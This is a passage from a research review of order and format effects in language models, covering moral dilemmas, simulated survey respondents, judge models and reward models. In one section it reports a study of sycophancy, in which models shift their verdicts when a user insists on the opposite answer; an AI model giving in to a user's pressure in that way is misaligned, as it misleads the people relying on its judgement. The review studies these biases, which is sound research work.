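Reasoning partly corrects order effects on moral questions, as it did on exam questions, but its benefit depends on the model and the bias being measured.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer options. The model read the dilemma and wrote what it would do, and two classifier models from different companies then labelled the decision as favouring the greater good, favouring the rule, or making no clear commitment. They did this for 23,035 answers from 21 configurations, and both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one classifier found a clear commitment and the other did not.

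High agreement between classifiers shows only that the written decisions were easy to classify. Their correlation with θ, the stance derived from the ratings, is better evidence that they reflect a stance. The median correlation across the configurations was 0.87. Huang's average of the balanced yes/no and letter questions agreed with the written decisions equally well. The dilemmas therefore came out in much the same order under three quite different ways of asking, which supports those who defend surveying models.

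However, all three methods used the same text for each dilemma. If the order in which the story presents the two courses of action influences the model, it would affect the ratings, the averaged answers and the written decisions alike, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

### Easier moral questions

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models about situations that are mostly much less difficult. The study is about sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user disagrees, but it includes checks for order effects. Its 240 items are short first-person accounts, such as one about pouring water on an open wound to clean it. The model has to say whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or morally acceptable.

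Each model judged each account 21 times with the two verdicts in one order and 12 times in the other. A verdict gained 2.1 points on average when it was listed first. The average effect in Gallup's telephone experiments was almost the same size but favoured the last option.

Although the averages are similar, a small order effect in a human poll comes from a minority of respondents, whereas in these models it comes from a minority of questions, presumably the ones that are hard for the model. For 82.7% of the combinations of model and account, all 33 answers were the same, so order had no visible effect. If every combination counts equally in the average, the effect must be about 12 points in the remaining 17.3%. The average effect on a benchmark made mostly of easy cases will therefore be small, even if order matters a good deal on the controversial cases for which people might want to consult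 a model.

GPT-5-mini was the main exception. When it had to give its verdict again later in the conversation, it favoured the first option by 15.8 points in a free reply ending in a fixed verdict line, but the last option by 23.3 points when answering yes or no and by 12.9 points when choosing between lettered options. The direction of the effect depended on the format, as in Huang's dilemmas. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study late, showed no order effect in either of the two checks that Huang and Zhang report for it.

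The sycophancy study also measured the same yes/no inconsistency as Huang, averaged over both orders. Before a user objected, it was at most 6.6 points for any model, compared with 40 points for Haiku 4.5 on Huang's dilemmas. The sycophancy study's easier questions probably explain part of this difference, but its models could also see their own earlier answer and so could try to be consistent with it. The bias grew when the user pushed back. After a user said they were certain of the opposite verdict, Sonnet 4.6's answers shifted 26 points towards "no", regardless of which verdict "no" expressed.

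### Do models keep their rank?

Some uses of these tests only compare models, for example to find the most traditional one. A bias that affected all models equally would not change the ranking. GYROval, the benchmark of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues, tests whether the ranking stays the same when the test conditions change. It has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible responses, and places models on two scales from the World Values Survey tradition. One runs from obedience to personal freedom and equality ("emancipative" values), and the other from sacred to secular values.

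Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a different temperature. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under different conditions. Different roles and themes involve different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would not reach 1 on those rows, and the figures in brackets give the estimated maximum.

| What changed | Obedient–emancipative | Sacred–secular |
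|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Theme of the scenario | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role of the model | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

The rankings were always more similar than chance would produce, but the scores changed a lot. Models chose the emancipative or secular response 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting as an agent. Models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there, while some others moved by nine places or more when their role changed. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on the emancipative scale. GYROval can therefore support the claim that one model is clearly more secular than another, but not a precise score or a detailed ranking.

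Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, so their study cannot show whether the ranking would change if the options were reordered. They had found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but no record remains of which models or how many scenarios it covered. The fixed order matters because the response that counts as emancipative or secular was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that consistently preferred the second option would look progressive in every role, theme and language.

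Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second on both scales in every role. In Huang's test with letters, the same model without reasoning favoured B by 40 points and the last position by 8. These biases may not carry over to scenarios with two fully described responses, and Sonnet 4.5 may well hold more emancipative values than its competitors. But we would expect stable rankings from either the biases or the values, and only reversing the options would distinguish the two explanations.

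### Irrelevant details

Other parts of the prompt can still affect a model's moral judgement even when the order of the options is balanced. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional descriptions, such as of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. For one set of scenarios, they asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a simple preference for one position cannot explain what they found there.

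In dilemmas where both actions broke some moral rule, the added text changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Even when one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant descriptions made Llama-3.2-3B about 30 points less likely to choose it. But compared with neutral descriptions, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of the 30-point drop came from adding text at all rather than from its emotional tone.

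Shaw and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did reasoning in the one small model where they tried it. The three open models in the main text experiments had only three or four billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model they tested, was consistently less affected, but it is also an older model. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can disrupt small models as much as order can, but it is weak evidence about current leading models.

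### What is true of frontier models

Frontier models still show order effects, but in most of them the effects are modest. In Huang's test with the letters A and B, the median position pull across the 23 configurations was about 4 points, and the pull was below 10 points in 20 of them. The median is somewhat higher than the 2 points typical of people answering two-option questions by telephone, though the models' dilemmas were probably harder. The three exceptions were Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, at 15 points, and the two configurations of Sonnet 5, at 22 and 29 points. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, Haiku 4.5 reached 33 points.

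Newer models do not reliably show smaller order effects. Sonnet 5 had a larger position pull than the older Sonnet 4.6, whose pull was about 1 point in the same test. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning and GPT-5.5 at its high setting had only small biases of every kind, but Opus 5 with reasoning turned off had noticeable pulls towards particular words, letters and positions. Some frontier models therefore still show order effects, though order does not generally decide their moral judgements. Huang led both studies that measured order effects directly in these models, so other researchers have yet to confirm the pattern.

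The moral judgements of several frontier models depend more on whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose", or asks for answers as words or letters, than on the order of the options. Reversing the options does not correct for either effect.

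## What is left once order is averaged out

Averaging a model's answers over several orders stops any option from benefiting from its place in the list. This helps only if the answers then reflect some opinion or knowledge. Sceptics suspect that many models have neither, and that their averaged answers would be spread evenly over the options. A large experiment on models from 2024 and earlier found something close to this.

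### The census experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The questions are about facts such as a person's sex, income, health insurance and military service. The researchers used first-token readout and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

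Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, scaled here so that it is 1 when all options have the same probability and 0 when one option has all of it. Among Americans, entropy differs greatly between questions. It is high for sex, because there are about as many men as women, and low for whether someone has given birth in the past 12 months, because most people answer "no". Each base model's entropy was similar on all the questions, and larger models had higher entropy.

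A pull towards the letter A explained much of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define a model's A-bias on a question as

A-bias = P(the model answers "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options and the probability is an average over the different orders. Each option has the label A equally often, so a model that responds only to the content of the options scores 0. One that always answers "A" scores 0.5 with two options and 0.8 with five. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It was about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

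Since A was always the first option, A-bias combines label pull and position pull. In a supplementary experiment with open models, the researchers varied labels and positions independently and found that label pull was usually stronger, especially in small models. They suspected that models favour "A" because many English sentences begin with that word. When they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, the small models favoured I. Labels such as R, S and N, which are about equally common in English, reduced label pull somewhat but increased position pull, so changing the letters does not solve the problem.

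To remove both pulls, the researchers averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, using at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options and at most 50 for OpenAI's models. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the options, regardless of the question or the model's size. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still generally more even than Americans' answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

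That last comparison is stricter than it sounds. The researchers measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(R ‖ C) = Σ R(x) · ln(R(x) / C(x)), summed over the options x,

where R is the model's distribution and C is the one they compare it with. Suppose 95% of people answer "no" to a question and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. In percentage points, the model is closer to the people (20 points away) than to an even split (25 points). But its divergence is 0.23 from the people and only 0.13 from the even split, because the measure heavily penalises probability on an answer that few people give. GPT-4 could therefore lean the right way on many questions and still count as closer to an even spread. The base models' answers were too even for this to explain their result.

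Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had the models fill in entire questionnaires, adding each answer to the prompt for the next question. They generated 100,000 questionnaires per model, or 500 for GPT-4, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real census responses. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, with or without averaging over orders. On the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used, its accuracy was at least 99%. Argyle and colleagues had got more realistic results by giving GPT-3 a real person's other answers first, so a model can be good at predicting a missing answer but poor at generating a whole set of responses.

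### Why evenly divided groups look best represented

Evenly split answers distort any score of whose views a model represents. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. It is 5 points away from a group in which 55% answer "yes". It is 30 points away from a group in which 80% do, and equally far from one in which 20% do, although those two groups hold opposite views. The score here measures how divided each group is, not which side the model favours.

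Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern for the populations of the 50 US states, and again on the opinion questions of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which cover about 60 American demographic groups and 60 national populations. Regardless of their training, models consistently appeared to best represent the group whose answers were most evenly spread.

This casts doubt on some of OpinionQA's early findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to Americans who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and represented widowed people and the over-65s poorly. On these questions, the groups closest to the models also have the most evenly spread answers among income, ideological and religious groups. The over-65s and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers among age groups and marital statuses.

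Santurkar and colleagues had also found that training on human preferences moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Three large chat models departed from the usual pattern when the options were in their original order, but not after averaging over orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suggest that order and label bias may have produced the apparent shift. If they are right, a developer who used the unadjusted scores to correct a model's politics would have been correcting for how the answer options were ordered and labelled.

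### Several explanations for the same average

An even split after averaging can mean quite different things. The table returns to the hypothetical question of whether a city should build a library or a park, and shows the percentage choosing the library:

| | Library first, label A | Library last, label B | Order-balanced share | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers "A" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
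| Population divided in half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model that guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The order-balanced share is 50% in all three cases, so readers can't tell them apart from the average alone. The spread across orders identifies the model that always answers "A", because reversing the list completely changes which option it chooses.

However, researchers cannot use the order effect to tell a random guesser from a model that reflects a divided population. To do that, they need questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, because a model that reflects the population will choose the majority's answer much more often than a random guesser will. The question about giving birth is a good test, and the base models failed it.

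Averaging can also create some of the evenness itself. Suppose a proportion w of the answers go to whichever option comes first, and a proportion s of the remaining answers go to the library. Then

p₁ = w + (1 − w)s

p₂ = (1 − w)s

order-balanced share = s + w(½ − s)

If w is 0.6 and s is 0.8, the library gets 92% when it comes first and 32% when it comes last, which averages to 62%. Averaging removes the advantage of position, but it also makes a preference of 80% look like one of 62%. When w is 1, the average is 50% whatever the value of s.

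The small models in the census experiment chose "A" nearly every time, so averaging over answer orders was almost certain to give an even result. That result shows that the multiple-choice format revealed nothing about these models, but they might still have contained information about the population. The larger base models are better evidence for the sceptics. Their answers were often close to even before averaging, so averaging cannot have been the main cause of the even result.

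### Is there really nothing underneath?

The prompts for the census questions described no person for the models to answer as, so "What is this person's sex?" had no answer and a 50–50 split was sensible. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried several other prompts on the open models, including an instruction to answer as if living in a US household, and the results hardly changed. However, that instruction specifies very little about the person answering.

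In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as real respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B only a respondent's sex, age and year of birth, the median correlation across questions between its average answers for each country and the real averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, while adding a wrong country's name made the results worse than giving no name. The model therefore had information about national differences but used it only when the prompt named a country.

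Later models also differ from the ones in the census experiment. Instruction-tuned models already varied more than base models, and for those with more than 70 billion parameters, further training seemed to bring the answers closer to the census. In Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas, the balanced answers agreed well with the models' ratings and written decisions, which would be very unlikely if only random guessing remained.

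The sceptical claim is thus well supported for base models answering without a persona through first-token readout, and fairly well supported for the early chat models, but it is not true of language models in general. Simulated respondents from current models tend to have the opposite fault, with too many of them giving the same answer.

### Errors that remain in current simulations

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans who took part in the World Values Survey. Each persona had 14 demographic characteristics and answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Asking all the questions in one prompt was faster and cheaper than spreading them over several, and it did about as well or slightly better.

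The simulated averages were wrong by 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on the method. On an evenly divided yes/no question, an error of that size would be almost 20 percentage points. The simulations were much worse at reproducing the variation between people. On average, the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the real standard deviation, and on eight questions every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For example, all of them considered benefits fraud never justifiable, while real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Answers about homosexuality were the main exception, with about two thirds of the real variation.

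A simple bias towards one end of the list does not explain this uniformity. The unanimous answer about fraud was at the start of its scale, but everyone agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better life, and "agree" was the last option on that question. Lam and colleagues used only one order, though, so order could account for part of the error in the averages.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found a similar problem in an older model. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real participants in the American National Election Studies and asked it to answer as each of them, rating their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from person to person. The statistical relationships between the personas' characteristics and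 their ratings often differed from those in the human data. Small changes in wording also changed the ratings, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

Averaging over orders cannot restore lost variation, and it may hide the loss. Suppose every simulated respondent chooses the first option on a five-point scale. If a researcher reverses the scale for half of them, half of the answers will be 1 and the other half 5. The public will look deeply polarised, although every simulated respondent followed the same rule.

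The links between simulated opinions can be wrong too. Lam and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related in the simulated and the real data. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.42 for immigration and 0.57 to 0.69 for ethics. With the single prompt, the average difference in V for the ethical questions was only 0.018, smaller than the 0.026 that Argyle and colleagues reported for GPT-3. An average difference near zero can therefore hide many links that are too strong and others that are too weak.

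The poor results in Smith and colleagues' September 2026 report for Pew Research Center came from digital twins, which are simulated respondents modelled on real individuals. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the report, adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. According to Pew's *Q&A* on the future of polling, AI estimates also understate how much the public disagrees.

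A simulation can exaggerate differences between groups while understating disagreement within them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, but a model has everyone in the first group support it and everyone in the second oppose it. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, and disagreement within each group disappears. If the groups are the same size, the overall result is still correct at 50%.

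### The scale itself can mislead a model

Wang found a different error. On 11 of the 42 questions, the simulated ranking of countries was roughly the reverse of the real one. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. For most questions, the prompt gave a range of numbers, such as 0–10, without explaining what the two ends meant. Ten of the 11 reversed questions had a scale whose numbers ran against the direction of the question, so the model probably read the scale backwards.

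When Wang added a few words to the prompt to describe the ends of the scale, the difference between these questions and the others practically disappeared. Averaging over orders would not have reduced this error, because the prompt contained no list of options to reorder. Even so, the error is easy to mistake for a response-order effect.

### Accurate averages, inaccurate individuals

Even where Wang's models ranked the countries correctly, they barely distinguished between respondents within a country. The median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028. A simple statistical model using only five demographic characteristics reached 0.210, so the survey contained usable information that the language models did not capture. When Wang repeated one simulation, 95% of the variation within countries was random variation between runs.

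Giving a model much more information about each person helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the answers of digital twins and those of the people they represented. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to held-out questions, but that figure measures something different from the result above. If 90% of people answer "no", a twin that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without distinguishing between people. The interviews and other survey answers gave about two thirds of the possible improvement over that kind of guessing, taking people's own consistency as the upper limit. That is a good result, and evidence that at least some simulations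 capture real differences between people.

### How order ranks among the errors

The table compares the error from using a single response order with the other errors. A single order misstates a share by half the order effect, because the order-balanced share lies midway between the shares from the two orders. The median position pull of 4 points in Huang's test with letters therefore amounts to an error of 2 points.

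| Error | Source | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Using one order of the options | Huang, current models | 2 points at the median, about 14 at most |
| Wrong averages | Lam and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 0.37 to 0.40 standard deviations |
| Too little variation | Lam and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation |
| Wrong links between opinions | Lam and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Correlation with the real pattern of 0.28 to 0.69 |
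| Wrong individuals | *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* | Average correlation of 0.20 |

Huang's models answered moral dilemmas without personas, so the comparison with the simulated surveys is only approximate. It still suggests that order is usually one of the smaller sources of error in current models, and the only one in the table that averaging over orders is designed to remove. But the 14 points for one version of Claude Sonnet 5 show that order can matter as much as any other source of error. Order can also affect comparisons between groups, as it seemed to with the simulated loneliness of young and old people in France.

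A larger simulated sample does not reduce errors that all the simulated respondents share. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents hardly changed the error. Ten times as many real respondents would reduce the random sampling error by about two thirds. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but one would expect this result from a bias built into the model.

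### Where simulations do better

Simulations are most accurate on familiar political questions. In a test by Verasight, the simulated approval rating for Donald Trump was about four points off, although errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. The simulation was much less accurate on newer and less polarised questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that using a more capable model, GPT-5 with reasoning, and giving it more information about the respondents did not consistently improve accuracy. The error on a question about immigration was 11.3 points.

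Election results provide a check on synthetic polls that does not rely on another survey. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic polls in 14 races had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. This measure gives extra weight to large misses. The gap is smaller than the synthetic polls' problems with individual respondents might suggest.

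Simulations can also be useful for comparisons. In Wang's study, the models ranked countries well on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80. Wang also cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. A treatment effect is the difference between two groups, so a bias that is the same in both groups cancels out. *Synthetic respondents*, an online list of studies, includes a consumer test in which simulated rankings of personal care products reached 90% of the reliability of people's own rankings, but the simulated answers varied too little to measure how much people liked the products.

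However, a much simpler method without a language model may do just as well. Wang estimated each country's answers by averaging those of its neighbours. This ranked the countries slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B did with full personas, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.44. Its typical error in estimating the actual level of opinion was also far smaller, at 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180.

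The model may also contain more information about public opinion than its simulated respondents' answers show. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) examines questions that let people tick several options. In panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, about half of the options were never chosen. With two of the five models tested, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had.

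Doudkin then asked the same models, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average error fell from 12.4 percentage points to 6.3, and this direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. Asking each simulated respondent for the probability of every option, instead of a definite choice, did about as well, with an average error of 5.3 points. The simulated people were therefore unnecessary for estimating the overall result, and a panel that matches a published survey may not be simulating individual people.

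The main promise of simulation is to provide information no survey has collected. Doudkin tested this on three narrow demographic groups whose results nobody had published. Neither the simulated panels nor the direct question did better than repeating the national figures.

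## How order effects carry into aggregated values and alignment targets

Asking a typical current model a question with the response options in only one order misstates an option's share of the answers by about two percentage points. That hardly matters in a survey report, but a value aggregator often turns shares into decisions, which an error of that size can change.

### When order changes the majority

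Let s be an option's order-balanced share and e its order effect, both in percentage points. The option then gets

p₁ = s + e/2 when it comes first

p₂ = s − e/2 when it comes last

With two options, the majority depends on the order if one of these shares is above 50% and the other below. This happens when

|s − 50| < |e| / 2

Reversing the order changes which option wins only if the order-balanced share is within half the order effect of 50%. For example, an option with an order-balanced share of 54% and an order effect of 20 points gets 64% when it comes first and 44% when it comes last, so it wins only when it comes first. With a share of 61%, it would get 71% or 51% and win in both orders.

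Suppose the order-balanced shares on a large set of questions are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. An order effect of 4 points, the median in Huang's test with letters, would change the majority answer on a tenth of these questions, because shares within 2 points of 50% cover 4 points of the 40-point range. An effect of 20 points would change it on half of them. Both fractions are probably too low, since order affects models most when two answers are about equally likely, which tends to happen on the close questions.

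### Why a larger sample does not help

If n simulated respondents answer independently, the sampling error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as n grows, but the order effect does not depend on n. The table continues the example of an option that gets 54% when order is balanced and 44% when it comes last. The total error combines the 10-point error from order with the sampling error.

| Simulated respondents | 95% interval around 44% | Typical total error |
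|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% to 54% | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 41% to 47% | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 43% to 45% | 10.0 points |

With 100 respondents, the interval almost reaches the order-balanced share. With 10,000, it is a tenth as wide and misses that share by 9 points, so the larger sample makes the wrong majority look more certain.

### Judge models that follow position

Many systems use a judge model instead of asking for a share. A judge model is a language model that reads two texts and picks the better one. Developers use judge models to rank AI systems and to produce training data, and a value aggregator could use one to choose between drafted statements. To test a judge for order effects, researchers swap the order of the texts and ask again. If the judge picks the same position both times, its verdict has reversed, because that position now holds the other text.

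In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Random inconsistency cannot explain rates this high. If a judge picks a given text with probability q regardless of order, its verdicts in the two orders differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models judge pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They kept the summaries to similar lengths because such judges tend to prefer longer ones. Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts reversed when the summaries were swapped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in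 both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

The size and direction of the effect also depend on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It favoured the second summary in 794 of these and the first in only one. On the same data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed for 142 pairs, and it favoured the second summary in 68 and the first in 38. Capable models can show the effect even when one text is objectively better. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.0% when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second.

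Asking a model the same question again does not reveal an order effect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. The gap was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both gave almost the same verdicts when asked again. It was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

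A model can score low on this measure and still give inconsistent verdicts, because biases towards the first and second positions can cancel out. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in 11.3% of Zarei and colleagues' pairs and whichever came second in 12.3%. Its score would be half a point, even though almost a quarter of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

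### Cycles and false rankings

Suppose a judge always picks the first text, and a system uses it to compare statements A, B and C in pairs. If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This cycle leaves no best statement. If the system orders each pair at random, a cycle occurs a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible arrangements produce one.

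If the system always lists the statements alphabetically, the same judge never produces a cycle. A beats B and C, and B beats C. The ranking is consistent but only reproduces alphabetical order, so the absence of cycles is not evidence that a judge compared the statements' content.

A better test is to look for cycles among verdicts that stay the same when the order of the responses is swapped. Zarei and colleagues did this for sets of three summaries and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets that had a consistent winner for every pair, but only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets met this condition, depending on the judge and layout. The judges' consistent preferences were almost always coherent, but most sets had too few of them to produce a ranking.

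### From verdicts to training data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used PaLM 2, a family of Google models, instead of people to compare the replies.

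When the order of the two texts was swapped, the largest version of PaLM 2 still chose the one in the same position for 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for a smaller version and 56% for the smallest. In these cases, the largest version nearly always favoured the first text, while the other two favoured the second. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities before training the reward model.

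The results support the view that order effects are a correctable error. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline model 71% of the time, and they preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to the baseline's 73% of the time. The rate for AI feedback was still 68% when the judge was the smallest version of PaLM 2. A judge that follows position on more than half of all pairs can apparently still provide useful training data once researchers average its judgments across the two orders.

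Without averaging, the consequences depend on how developers order the replies in each pair. Lee and colleagues' reward model scores one reply at a time, so it has no information about position. If the order is random, a judge's position bias adds contradictory labels, which weaken the training signal but do not favour any kind of reply. If the order is linked to content, for instance if the newer model's reply always comes first, the reward model can learn to favour whatever distinguishes the newer model's replies. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states more generally that additional feedback averages out random errors, but a systematic bias remains and training amplifies it.

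Some evaluators read both replies at once and can learn a position pull directly. One example is in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). Let s(c, r) be the evaluator's score when the reply that people chose, c, comes before the one they rejected, r. A positive score favours the first reply. The score then has two parts:

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

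If s(c, r) is 2.5 and s(r, c) is 0.5, the content part is 1 and the order part is 1.5. The content part correctly favors c, but the order part is larger, so the evaluator picks the first reply in both orders. In the actual evaluator, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The researchers did not notice this at first because their test always put the preferred reply first. When they swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%.

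A similar problem affected RRM-7B, a reward model tested in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). It scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6 with them in the other.

### Treating order-dependence as indifference

If a model's choice between two options reverses when their order is swapped, averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that this split is the model's real answer because the model is indifferent between the options.

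Their study asked whether models have coherent values. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and put each pair to the models in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If the formula predicts the choices well, a single ranking can describe them. It predicted the choices of larger models better, and cycles fell below 1% in the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

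Mazeika and colleagues illustrate indifference with GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car. The model answered "A" whichever option was listed first, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference when it has to choose. As further evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

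The greater accuracy does not establish this. An ordinary bias toward a position or label that decides the answer whenever a preference is weak would also cancel out in the average, and the predictions would improve just as much. The car example has the same weakness. Someone exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, a better description would be that layout decides its answer within a certain range. The three amounts are too far apart to show whether this happens.

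Another way to test the claim is to include answers that express indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when stating their preferences, and they chose one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choices therefore hide a lack of clear preference, although "Depends" may indicate a need for more information rather than indifference.

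Zarei and colleagues' results fit the indifference reading less well. When they let judges answer "Equal", DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its verdict depended on the order in 69.8% of pairs. Across all the judges, the summaries were hardly more similar in pairs where the verdict reversed than in pairs where it stayed the same. Nearly all the summaries were very similar, though, so the judges may have had little to base a preference on in either group. Judging summaries also differs from choosing between outcomes. The evidence best supports a modest version of the claim, that position often determines the choice when a preference is weak, without the model using position to communicate anything.

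Models can also be inconsistent for reasons other than order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must kill one of two people or groups. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant inconsistencies remained even with the order and wording held fixed. The researchers suggest that a model's choices combine several rankings, each coherent by itself.

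Mazeika and colleagues' formula rules out cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. Chawla and colleagues' general test is stricter than a search for cycles, because it requires the preference for x over z to be at least as strong as both the preference for x over y and the preference for y over z. Choices that follow the formula can still break this rule, because outcomes may have different variances, so failing the test is not always evidence against the formula.

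### Do models rank moral values?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's moral choices fit any ranking. They used seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each prompt described violations of two principles and asked which was morally worse. Five models each judged all 21 possible pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

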